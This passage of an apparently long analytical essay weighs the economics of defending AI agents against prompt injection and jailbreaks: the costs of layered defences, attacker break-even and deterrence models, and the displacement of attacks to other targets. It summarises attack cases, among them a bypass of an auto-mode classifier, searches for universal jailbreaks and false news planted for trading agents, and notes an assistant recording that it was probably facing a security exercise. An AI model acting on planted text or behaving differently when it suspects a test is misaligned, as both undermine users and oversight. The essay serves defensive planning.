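| Delimiters around fetched text, tool filter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 0.60 |
| Action checker, text cleaner | 0.0% | 50.0% | 3.03 |
| Spotlighting, two text cleaners, action checker | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.14 |

The lightest pair used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, probably because the tool filter gave the model fewer tool descriptions to read. The four-layer stack adds two layers to the action checker and text cleaner in the row above it. Those two layers did not measurably improve security on this test, because the attack success rate was already zero, and they cut the share of completed tasks from 50% to 5%.

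Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the stack's 38 failed tasks to interactions between layers. In a separate test, Spotlighting inserted its marker into a file's number, so the file tool could not find the file.

Better engineering can recover some of this loss. When Chen and colleagues made the stack track where cleaned text came from, it completed 35% of tasks and still stopped every fixed attack. The original stack completed about half of the tasks with two other models, so the 5% completion rate partly reflects the model they used.

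The light pair and the four-layer stack each let through 8% of the attacks tailored to them. Without defences, the attacks tailored to the pair would have succeeded 18% of the time, and those tailored to the stack 14%.

Not every second layer offered such a good trade-off between security and task completion. Pairing a text defence with a limit or check on tool use lowered the average attack success rate by only 0.5 percentage points compared with the better layer alone. Pairing two text defences lowered it by 0.3 points. Task completion was 16 and 20 points lower, respectively, than with whichever layer completed more tasks alone.

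Layers that rarely intervene can add much less overhead. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences for an agent's long-term memory on ordinary conversations without attacks. Two of the four never blocked anything. Together, the four increased token use by 4.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

Accuracy alone can hide some of the damage, however. One of the defences withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions. A reviewer judged 48 of 50 sampled removals unjustified, but only three of them coincided with a correct answer becoming wrong. Bhowmik also cites a much more damaging case from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which a single detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, a drop of two fifths.

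### When to stop adding layers

Another layer is worth adding as long as the expected loss it prevents exceeds its running cost plus the value of the legitimate work it blocks. Suppose attackers make *N* attempts a month, of which a share *M* succeeds against the existing defences, and each success costs *L*. If the new layer misses a share *q* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it is worth adding when

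*N* × *M* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *C* + *B*,

where *C* is the layer's monthly running cost and *B* is the monthly value of the additional legitimate work it blocks. Each layer lowers *M*, so the next one has less loss left to prevent. Its running cost doesn't fall in the same way, because it has to check all the traffic and not just the attacks.

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 legitimate tasks a month and faces 500 injection attempts, of which 10% succeed. Each success costs $2,000, so the expected loss is $100,000 a month. A model judge would stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It costs one cent per task, or $1,000 a month, and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate tasks. If a completed task is worth $6, the blocked work costs another $6,000. The judge prevents $90,000 in expected losses for $7,000, so it is worth having.

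This leaves five successful attacks a month, with an expected loss of $10,000. The table compares four candidates for the second layer.

| Second layer | Remaining attacks stopped | Loss prevented | Running cost | Extra work blocked | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 90% | $9,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Correlated judge (ρ = 0.4) | 54% | $5,400 | $1,000 | $6,000 | −$1,600 |
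| Correlated judge, half of whose false alarms repeat the first judge's | 54% | $5,400 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,400 |
| Simple rule that wrongly blocks 0.2% of tasks | 50% | $5,000 | almost nothing | $1,200 | $3,800 |

All three judges have the same miss rate when tested alone, but only two are worth adding. Correlation with the first judge reduces the loss a second judge prevents, and it can also reduce the additional legitimate work the second judge blocks. A host therefore has to measure both effects with all the layers running together. The simple rule stops the fewest attacks but gives the largest net benefit, because it interferes with so little legitimate work.

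The average loss from an attack is usually hard to estimate, so it helps to calculate how large that loss must be for a judge to pay for itself. The independent judge stops 4.5 attacks a month and wrongly blocks 1,000 tasks, so it pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than about $1,560. The correlated judge with separate false alarms stops 2.7 attacks, and it pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than about $2,590.

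A second independent judge reduces the expected loss to $1,000 a month, so the host should not add a third for $7,000. If the number of attempts or the loss per success were ten times as high, a third independent judge would prevent a loss of $9,000 and would be worth adding. If the judges were correlated and each stopped 54% of what reached it, the host would need about three to match one independent judge. The Sonnet judge in Yang's test stopped only about 10% of what the other two Claude judges had let through.

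The same rule can show that a layer should be removed. Against the first attacker in the jailbreak study, the guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless requests. Adding the six other safeguards reduced successful attacks to 2.3% but raised refusals to 83%. Those six would be worth keeping only if preventing one successful attack justified refusing a very large number of harmless requests.

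The values of *M* and *q* should come from attacks tailored to the whole stack. If attackers learn to get past the second judge in the example 90% of the time, the judge prevents only $1,000 of losses a month and isn't worth its cost, even if it scored well on a fixed test. The calculation also holds the number of attempts constant, although a new layer may make attackers give up or switch paths.

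## When a higher attack cost deters

A defence deters an attacker when it makes an attack cost more than the attacker expects to earn. Probabilistic mitigations always leave some attacks that work, but they can still prevent harm if nobody finds it worthwhile to look for those attacks.

### "99% is a failing grade"

The developer Simon Willison has argued since 2022 that such defences are not good enough. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) writes that "99% is a failing grade" in application security because an attacker will find the 1% that gets through. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he gives the same grade to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. The argument rests on four premises: a gap exists, attackers will find it, finding it takes little time or money, and one success is ruinous.

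Any fixed defence almost certainly has a gap. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, cite Apostol Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. But developers also update their defences, and Majumdar and Chavan prove that testing and repair eventually close every gap if the set of attacks is finite, each remaining attack has some minimum chance of discovery in every round, every repair works, and no later update undoes a repair. With *N* attacks and a minimum chance of ε, the probability that any gap remains after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ. For 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance, this bound falls below 5% after about 990 rounds. If new tools and longer inputs keep adding attacks, each gap still eventually closes, but at least one may always be open.

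Willison (2025) points out that parameterised queries, applied correctly, stop SQL injection completely, in answer to the frequent objection that no security fix is perfect. Language models have no equivalent fix, so the choice is often between imperfect defences. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, discusses a test in which 1,053 paid developers each encountered one clearly dangerous command while working with a coding agent. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still get through.

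The Economist article that Willison criticised in 2025 was more tolerant of imperfection. It praised Victorian engineers, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. Redundancy works for a bridge because traffic, unlike an attacker, doesn't seek out the weakest girder.

Evidence that attackers will find the gap is mixed. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted its secret. If the emails were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05%. The assistant may also have been unusually suspicious. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise, according to the developer's account, *What happens when you put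 an AI agent's email on Hacker News*.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Within weeks of publication, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with a method that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) later added a correction saying that the model never followed planted instructions, so this was not a classic prompt injection. A specialist with a few weeks may therefore succeed where amateurs using an old trick will often fail.

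The cost of finding a gap also varies more than the argument suggests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the average cost of using random search to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that the cost varies more than a hundredfold across models. Prompt injections may cost more or less to find than jailbreaks, but there is little reason to expect them all to be cheap.

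Whether one successful attack is ruinous depends on what the agent can do. A user can rewrite a spoiled draft but can't recall a tax return that has reached a thief. If each success costs a host a $20 refund, a 1% success rate may be an ordinary business expense. Willison's advice after the email challenge was accordingly narrower than the slogan. Training had made attacks much harder, but he still would not recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

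### The break-even point

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth *B*. An attempt then earns *pB* on average, so it pays if

*B* > *c*/*p*.

The right-hand side is the average cost of a successful attack. *TRACE* (2026) calculates this for jailbreaks by dividing the average amount spent per target by the success rate, and scores a defence by how many times it multiplies that cost.

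If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 20% of the time, a success costs $0.50 on average. A defence that cuts the success rate to 1% raises that cost to $10. This deters an attacker who stands to gain $5 from a success, but not one who stands to gain $50, whose average profit per success falls only from $49.50 to $40.

Since *p* is e^(−*X*) on a path with total effort *X*, a successful attack costs *c* × e^(*X*), and each additional 2.30 units of effort multiplies that cost by ten. An attacker who can choose among paths will take the cheapest one, so extra effort on the other paths does not deter that attacker.

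The attacker with $50 to gain may do as much harm as before. With a constant 1% chance per attempt and no limit on retries, this attacker still gets the file but needs 100 attempts on average instead of five. When attackers can retry freely, a lower success rate reduces harm only if it raises the cost of a success above what some of them would gain.

Attackers with the least to gain give up first. Suppose that 900 attackers would each gain $5, 90 would gain $50 and ten would gain $5,000, and that victims lose what attackers gain. Raising the cost of an attack from $0.50 to $10 would stop 90% of the attackers but prevent less than 8% of the harm. Raising it to just above $50 would stop 99% of the attackers but prevent only 15% of the harm. A host that judged either defence by the number of attacks it stopped would greatly overestimate its benefit.

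The $0.10 in this example is only a round number. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that 460 trials cost $0.358, less than a tenth of a cent each. At that cost and a 1% success rate, a successful attack would cost about 8 cents on average, which would not deter even the attacker with $5 to gain. But that figure covers only a researcher's model use, and a criminal also has to obtain accounts, turn stolen data into money and avoid getting caught.

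These other costs can matter more than the cost of the attempt itself. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of losing an account worth $50, the expected cost of an attempt rises by $1. At the original $0.10 per attempt and a 1% success rate, this raises the expected cost of a success from $10 to $110. Detection that leads to a closed account can therefore deter more attackers than another filter, if accounts are expensive to replace.

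The target sometimes pays more per attempt than the attacker does. The email challenge used about $500 of model tokens, roughly 8 cents per email, while the senders paid almost nothing.

### One search, many victims

An attacker who practises on a copy of the assistant pays for the search once and can then use the result on many people. If the search costs *K* and the attacker targets *V* victims once each, the attack pays if

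*B* > (*c* + *K*/*V*)/*p*.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts the cost of training its automated injection system at about $20 in model fees, plus a subscription to a coding assistant. Suppose a $20 search produces a text that works on half of all victims, and each attempt still costs $0.10 to send. Without the search, the attacker would send texts that work 1% of the time, which costs $10 per success.

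| Victims | Price of a success with the practised text |
|---|---|
| 1 | $40.20 |
| 5 | $8.20 |
| 100 | $0.60 |
| 1,000 | $0.24 |

An attacker loses money on the search if there is only one victim, but recovers the cost by the fifth. With 1,000 victims, the cost per victim falls below the $0.50 that attackers paid before the defence existed. A defence that looks expensive to beat in a test against one target may therefore not deter any attacker who targets all of a product's users.

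An attacker can also spread the cost of a search across products. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the report on the contest with 464 participants, found that attacks on the most robust models carried over to other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who pays for a difficult search against a robust model can recover part of the cost by attacking users of weaker products. But *Agent Against Agent* notes that attackers trained by reinforcement learning can need more than $100 worth of queries and often do poorly against a model they weren't trained on, which makes their cost harder to spread.

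*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an attacker plants a false news item for automated trading agents to read. Writing the item costs less than a cent, and each additional victim costs nothing. The paper calculates that the attacker could make up to about $10 per agent by trading ahead of the orders the story triggers. With 1,000 agents reading the same feed, the attack would break even at a success rate of one in a million. The agents act on a false story rather than a planted command, but the costs are similar for any text that many agents read. Raising the attacker's costs would work better here if the agents differed enough that the attacker had to search for a working attack on each one.

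### Varian's attacker

At the end of the paper on free riding, Varian adds an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's. The defender puts in *x*, the attacker puts in *y*, and the system works with probability *P*(*x* − *y*). If a failure is worth *w* to the attacker and a unit of effort costs *d*, the attacker's payoff is

*w*[1 − *P*(*x* − *y*)] − *dy*.

The defender gains *v* from a working system and pays *c* per unit of effort. Setting the derivative of each payoff to zero gives *vP*′(*x* − *y*) = *c* for the defender and *wP*′(*x* − *y*) = *d* for the attacker. Both conditions can hold only if *c*/*v* equals *d*/*w*. Otherwise, Varian concludes, the outcome depends on who has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker's is lower, the defender must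 make the greatest possible effort, and the attacker keeps attacking.

The problem with this conclusion is that the point where the slope of the attacker's payoff is zero is the attacker's worst choice, not the best. Earlier in the paper, Varian assumes that *P* is concave, meaning that each extra unit of net effort adds less reliability. *P*″ is therefore negative, so the second derivative of the attacker's payoff, −*wP*″(*x* − *y*), is positive and the payoff is convex in *y*.

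Suppose *P* is 1 − e^(−(*x* − *y*)) when *x* exceeds *y* and zero otherwise, a failure is worth 10 to the attacker, and effort costs the attacker 2 per unit. The defender puts in 3 units of effort. The attacker's first-order condition gives 1.39 units of effort and a payoff of −0.78. The attacker would get 0.50 by doing nothing, because the system sometimes fails even without an attack, and 4 by matching the defender's 3 units. With a concave *P*, an attacker should do either nothing or as much as possible.

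With enough resources, this attacker would keep attacking until the defender supplied about 4.97 units, whereas Varian's conditions imply that it gives up once the defender supplies more than 1.61. Varian's conclusion still holds for attackers with few resources. Against a defence of 2 units, an attacker who can supply at most half a unit does better not to attack, while one who can supply a whole unit attacks. Varian's model is useful for the intuition that relative costs and benefits decide who gives up, but its formulas don't predict when that happens.

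### A race to find the hole

Majumdar and Chavan's model avoids this problem. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. The defender commits first, and then both sides race to find the same hole in an AI system.

The defender chooses a discovery rate *m*, at which testing finds and closes the hole, and a repair rate μ, at which the defender ends an intrusion that has already begun. An intrusion lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort *a*, which costs *c*ₐ per unit and finds the hole at rate *ra*. Each unit of time inside the system is worth *v* to the attacker. Because all three waiting times are random with constant rates, the attacker wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), for an expected payoff of

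(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c*ₐ*a*.

The first small unit of effort brings in *vr*/(*m*μ) and costs *c*ₐ. Each later unit brings in less, so if the first doesn't pay, none will. The attack therefore stops when

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*ₐ.

Call the right-hand side θ. Below this threshold, the attacker adds effort until the next unit just pays for itself, which happens when *ra* + *m* equals √(θ*m*/μ). The defender wins the race with probability *m*/(*ra* + *m*), so the probability of a compromise is

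1 − √(*m*μ/θ).

In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, θ is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, so the system is compromised half the time. A fourfold rise in the discovery rate brings *m*μ to 4 and stops the attack. If the attackers' search cost, *c*ₐ, then falls to a quarter, θ rises to 16 and the probability of a compromise returns to 50%, even though the defender is doing four times as much testing as at the start.

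Attack effort is a misleading guide to progress, because a host that sees more attacks after improving its tests may still be safer. With repair fixed at 1, raising the discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's optimal effort from 0.75 to 1, but lowers the probability of a compromise from 75% to 50%. Raising the discovery rate further to 2.25 brings the effort back to 0.75 and lowers the probability to 25%.

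Filters and model training can be modeled as reductions in *r*. If a new layer blocks 90% of the attacks that a searcher would otherwise find, *r* and θ both fall to a tenth of their previous values. This has the same effect on the probability of a compromise as a tenfold increase in discovery.

Repair deters an attacker only if access becomes more valuable the longer it lasts, as when someone can read each day's new email. A thief who wants last year's tax return gets the full value *B* at once. The condition for deterrence then becomes *m* ≥ *rB*/*c*ₐ, and faster repair no longer helps. Willison's worry about irreversible damage is also strongest in this case.

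### Whether deterrence is worth buying

A defender who can deter an attack may still prefer not to. Let κ be the cost of raising the discovery rate by one unit and *L* the defender's loss per unit of time during a compromise. For a fixed repair rate, Majumdar and Chavan find three regimes:

- If discovery is expensive, the defender buys none beyond the existing level and accepts the risk.
- If its cost is moderate, the defender buys some, and attacks continue.
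- If κ is at most *L*/(2θ), the defender buys just enough to deter the attack.

When θ = 4, *L* = 8 and both rates start at 1, the boundaries are κ = 2 and κ = 1. The table shows a worked example for each regime.

| Cost of discovery, κ | Best discovery rate | Probability of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost | Total cost with full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 7.50 |
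| 1.5 | 1.78 | 33% | 1.17 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0% | 2.40 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

In the middle case, full deterrence would cost more than the defender expects to lose by doing nothing. Some spending is still worthwhile because the first improvements reduce risk more per dollar than the last ones.

Cheaper attacks can make a rational defender spend less. If automated attack tools make searching four times cheaper for attackers in the last case, deterrence would require a discovery rate of 16 at a cost of 12. The defender's best choice is then to cut the discovery rate from 4 to about 1.56 and accept a 69% probability of compromise. If the same tools also make the defender's own testing four times cheaper, deterrence costs 3.00, only a little more than the original 2.40, and is again the best choice. The defender's best choice therefore depends largely on whether the tools help defenders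 as much as they help attackers.

Deterrence can cost less when the defender buys faster repair as well as discovery. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, it costs 3.40 with discovery alone and 2.58 with both. In another, the attack continues and succeeds a third of the time with or without added repair, but adding repair cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.33 to 0.20. When attacks are very cheap, it can be best to spend only on repair.

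The numbers are illustrative, and the paper's simulations check the mathematics but don't test the model against real attackers. The model also assumes the attacker knows the defender's rates accurately. In practice, a host that keeps its testing secret may fail to deter anyone, even if it has spent enough, because attackers who underestimate the defence will still try.

### Why a partial defence can be a poor bargain

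Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, give the attacker a simpler choice: how many attempts to make. Each costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *s*, and a breach is worth *G*. The attacker maximises

*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)ʸ] − *cy*,

where *y* is the number of attempts. The best number is zero if *s* is at most 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*). For small values this is almost exactly *c*/*G*, which is the break-even formula again. Ebel and Mitra call the defender's cost of getting down to this point the "price of deterrence".

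The table applies their solution to the attacker who pays $0.10 per attempt and stands to gain $50.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts planned | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 99% |
| 1% | 161 | 80% |
| 0.54% | 184 | 63% |
| 0.3% | 135 | 33% |
| just under 0.2% | 0 | 0% |

As the defence improves, the attacker at first makes more attempts. The number peaks at a success rate of 0.54%, where the attacker plans to spend 1/e, or 37%, of the possible gain.

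The first cut in the success rate, from 20% to 1%, takes 3.00 units of defensive effort and lowers the probability of a breach by only 19 percentage points. The remaining cut to 0.2% takes another 1.61 units and lowers it by 80 points. Returns increase as the defence approaches the threshold, so a defender who stops at 1% has made most of the effort but misses most of the benefit. The drop in breach probability at the threshold would be even sharper against an attacker who checks the result of each attempt. While the success rate stays above 0.2%, another try is always worth its cost, so this attacker continues until one works.

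These increasing returns can make the defender's best decision change abruptly. Ebel and Mitra call the possible decisions "all in", "some" and "none". In one example, a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and costs the defender the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The defender should pay for full deterrence if each attempt would initially succeed less than about 80% of the time. If the rate is higher, the defender should spend nothing, because full deterrence is too expensive and a cheaper partial defence might only provoke more attempts.

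An older and better-known rule gives much lower limits on spending. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in 2002 in which the defender spends money to reduce the probability of a breach and the threat stays fixed. Suppose the expected loss is *E* and spending *z* multiplies it by e^(−*kz*). The defender stops when another dollar saves only a dollar, at *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), which never exceeds 1/e. With an expected loss of $100,000, the defender should spend at most about $37,000. Gordon and Loeb proved the 1/e limit for two families of functions, and later researchers extended it to a wider class.

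Ebel and Mitra show that the limit can fail when the attacker responds to the defence. The last part of the spending can deter the attack altogether, so a defender may reasonably spend close to the whole potential loss. A company that applied the 37% rule to an agent that attackers can probe at will might stop just before its spending became worthwhile.

The defender in Majumdar and Chavan's model doesn't face these jumps, because each improvement in discovery lowers the probability of a compromise by less than the one before. Their model fits an attacker looking for a flaw that the developer may find and fix first, while Ebel and Mitra's fits one who keeps sending messages to a single mailbox behind an unchanging defence. A host that repairs flaws quickly can therefore justify a moderate investment more easily than one that installs a filter and doesn't update it.

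### Caps that change nothing

The models so far assume that a lower success rate makes an attack less attractive. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail when attackers compete. In its model, two websites sell the same thing through an AI search engine, and either can plant text to push the other out of the results. If both succeed, the results get worse and the market shrinks. Each site holds back as long as the other does, but once either attacks, both attack from then on.

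Let *p* be the success rate and *c* the cost of an attack, as a share of the market's value in one round. Let δ be the weight that a site gives to the next round's profit relative to this one's, and β the share of the market's value that remains when both attacks succeed. Attacking is better than holding back if

(1 − δ)*p* − δ(1 − β)*p*² − 2*c* > 0.

The first term is the immediate gain from an attack, and the second is the later damage from mutual attacks. Suppose δ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and *c* is 0.05. If attacks always succeed, the left-hand side is −0.06, and the sites don't attack each other because the later damage would outweigh the immediate gain. If attacks succeed 56% of the time, the left-hand side is +0.01 and attacking becomes worthwhile, so a defence that lowered the success rate from 100% to 56% would cause attacks rather than prevent them.

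Suppose each site can choose how strong an attack to make, up to a cap that the search engine enforces. Both prefer a success rate of 56%, so a cap at 80% has no effect. Hu calls this a "futile defense region". In this example, a cap stops the sites from attacking each other only if it is below 38%.

A thief who steals from a mailbox doesn't fear retaliation from a rival, so the part of the result that depends on mutual damage doesn't apply. A cap on the success rate can still be futile if better attacks cost more to make. Suppose a file is worth $50 and an attack with success rate *p* costs $50 × *p*². The thief's profit peaks at $12.50, with a success rate of 50%, so a cap at 80% changes nothing. A cap at 10% still leaves a profit of $4.50, because an attack that weak costs only $0.50.

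Hu recommends measures that penalise attackers whether or not they succeed. Suppose every attempt by this thief also costs a fixed $5, for instance in lost accounts. The fixed cost alone doesn't deter the thief, because the best attack still makes $7.50. The 10% cap alone doesn't either, but with both in place the best attack loses $0.50.

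## When attacks move to another target

An attacker who finds one mailbox too hard to attack may give up or move to another. Moving to another target is called displacement. It can happen within one system, as when attackers respond to a new classifier on web pages by planting their text in calendar invitations. It can also happen between victims, when attackers pass over a well-defended company and attack its competitor's customers.

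Where an attack moves determines who bears the loss. If it moves to another path into the same agent, the host still bears the loss and has good reason to find out. If it moves to another company, the first host's losses fall and its records show a successful defence. The loss then falls on someone who had no part in the decision, which economists call an externality.

### Two hosts and a hundred attackers

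Suppose two companies run similar assistants. Every month, 100 attackers make one attempt each against whichever assistant is easier to attack, splitting evenly if neither is easier. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and each success costs the targeted company $10,000. For $20,000 a month, either company can buy a classifier that cuts the success rate against its assistant to 9%. An attempt is still profitable under the break-even formula, so no attacker gives up.

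| Who has the classifier | Host A's loss | Host B's loss | Total losses | Spending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Only A | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Both | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |

If only host A buys the classifier, its losses fall from $50,000 to zero. Total losses stay at $100,000, because all 100 attackers now go to host B. The classifier has a private benefit of $50,000 and no social benefit.

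Host B then has good reason to buy a classifier too, since that cuts its costs from $100,000 to $65,000 a month. The attackers split evenly again, and each host now pays $65,000 instead of the original $50,000. Neither host can drop its classifier without attracting every attacker. Both therefore spend too much on defence, unlike the households with the city wall, which spent too little.

If a better classifier cut the success rate to 5%, the first buyer would still shift the whole loss onto the other host. Once both hosts had it, however, each would pay $45,000 in total, less than at the start. The social value of a defence therefore depends on how much harm it prevents when everyone has it. The example also depends on every attacker comparing the two hosts. If half of them stayed with their original target, host A's purchase of the weaker classifier would reduce total losses slightly, to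 $97,500.

### The iterated weakest link

Displacement between paths is the subject of a model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore. In the version that Böhme and Moore (2010) describe, a defender faces a number of threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate how expensive each threat is for an attacker to carry out. The attacker knows the true costs. Each round has three steps:

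1. The defender chooses which threats to block.
2. The attacker finds the cheapest threat that is still open and exploits it if that pays.
3. The defender sees which threat the attacker used and can block it in the next round.

The attacker then moves to the next cheapest threat, and this continues until none of the open threats is profitable.

Waiting for attacks can be rational under these conditions. Suppose an agent has four paths, and protecting each one costs $3,000 a month. The host knows that attacks would be profitable on exactly two of the paths, but not which two. Each month with an attack costs the host $10,000.

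Protecting all four paths for a year would cost $144,000, while doing nothing would cost $120,000. If the host had to decide once for the whole year, doing nothing would be its best choice, because a partial defence would probably leave a profitable path open. If it can respond to attacks, it loses $10,000 in the first month and then protects the path the attacker used. It loses another $10,000 in the second month, protects the second path, and is not attacked again. These losses, plus 11 months of protection for the first path and ten for the second, add up to $83,000 for the year.

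Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategy for a defender with 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after it $1,000 more. An attack costs the defender $25,000. In the table, the return is the net benefit of security spending as a share of that spending.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if the defender decides once | Rounds with an attack | Return | Initial defences if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack | Return |
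|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 threats that are cheapest to carry out, and the twelfth costs the attacker $26,000. At an uncertainty level of 1, a defender who can wait suffers more than twice as many attacks as one who must decide in advance, but earns a much higher return because they avoid paying to block threats that nobody would have used. At higher levels, a defender who must decide in advance gives up defending altogether. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending rather than a sign of negligence. If defences require a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender who can add more later should start with more of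 them.

Waiting works only if the host can see the attacks and survive them. A thief who copies a tax return without leaving a trace doesn't reveal which path needs protection. If each attack in the four-path example cost $100,000, waiting would cost $263,000 over the year, while protecting every path from the start would cost much less. The calculation also covers only the defender's own costs, as Böhme and Moore acknowledge. A host may learn about a weak path from the theft of a user's tax return, but the user bears much of the loss.

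The evidence comes from British payment cards. When UK banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops declined. Criminals kept cloning cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks. Fraud also rose sharply in purchases made without the card present, such as online orders. The banks had correctly predicted lower losses from lost and stolen cards within the UK but had not expected criminals to change methods so quickly. Many banks then began giving customers card readers that checked the PIN for online transactions, which started another round of attack and defence.

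The foreign withdrawals are good evidence of displacement, because the criminals used the same kind of cloned card in a place with weaker checks. The rise in online fraud is weaker evidence, since online shopping was growing anyway. Böhme and Moore also describe displacement between organisations. Criminals who control networks of hijacked computers concentrate on the most irresponsible internet providers, and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down.

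### The weakest-target game

*Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags and colleagues, also models displacement between victims. In its weakest-target game, the attacker compromises only the player with the least protection and leaves the others unharmed, whereas in a weakest-link system that player's low effort would expose everyone. The game describes an attacker who needs a machine, for instance to send spam, and doesn't care whose it is.

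Each player chooses a level of protection *e* and a level of self-insurance *s*, both between 0 and 1. Full protection costs *b*, full insurance costs *c*, and the expected loss without either is *E*. The least protected player has an expected cost of

*E*(1 − *s*) + *be* + *cs*,

and everyone else pays only *be* + *cs*.

No fixed set of choices is stable. If all players have the same low level of protection, any one of them can escape the attack by adding a little more. As the others do the same, the level rises until protection costs too much, and someone drops to zero. In equilibrium, the players therefore choose their levels at random.

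Suppose there are ten players, the expected loss is 10, full protection costs 5 and full insurance costs 4. Each player buys insurance and no protection with probability

1 − (*c*/*E*)^(1/(*N* − 1)),

which is about 10% for *N* = 10. Otherwise the player buys no insurance and picks a random protection level up to 0.8, at which protection costs as much as insurance. All these choices have an expected cost of 4, because a player who spends less on protection runs a higher risk of being the victim.

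In equilibrium, the group's expected cost is 40, made up of about 32 for protection, 4 for insurance and 4 in uninsured losses. Almost all of that protection only shifts the attack to another player. Someone who could direct all ten players would do far better by leaving one player unprotected but fully insured, at a cost of 4, and giving the other nine a token amount of protection. The attacker would always choose the insured player, and the group would pay little more than 4.

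A player who self-insures and buys no protection draws the attack away from the other players, whereas one who buys more protection pushes it towards them. With two players, each self-insures 60% of the time, because either is quite likely to be the weakest. In a larger group, more players gamble on protection. Self-insurance often works poorly for an AI agent. For example, a backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't make a leaked tax return secret again.

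Grossklags and colleagues suggest replacing the sacrificed player with a honeypot, a computer built to attract attackers. A host might set up mailboxes full of invented tax returns. These would divert attacks and show the host which methods attackers use.

In this game, an attack on the weakest player always succeeds. In a second version, protection also lowers the attacker's chance of success, so full protection for everyone stops the attack. If full protection costs 2 and insurance 4, all ten players protect themselves fully, at a total cost of 20. Nobody suffers a loss, but a single insured decoy would cost less. Grossklags and colleagues derived these results mathematically for identical players who care only about average costs. Real hosts differ in both their defences and the value of their data, so an attacker may prefer a well-defended bank to an unprotected hobbyist.

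### Mass attackers and targeted attackers

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley dispute the idea that most attackers look for the weakest victim. Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, which is hard to explain if everyone faces a weakest-link attacker. They argue that someone who attacks large numbers of people has to profit on average, and so faces the sum of everyone's efforts. For example, knowing the name of a victim's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

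Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 preparing an injection and sends it to 100,000 assistants at no further cost. It works on one unprotected assistant in 1,000, and each success earns $20, so the campaign brings in $2,000. A user who installs a filter that blocks the text reduces the attacker's expected revenue by two cents. The filter doesn't divert attacks to other users, because the attacker was already targeting everyone. Once more than half of the users have the filter, the campaign loses money, and users without the filter are safe too. Protection therefore has a positive externality, which gives users a reason to free ride on each other's filters. But a mass attacker still chooses which product's users to attack, so attacks can move between products even if they don't move between users.

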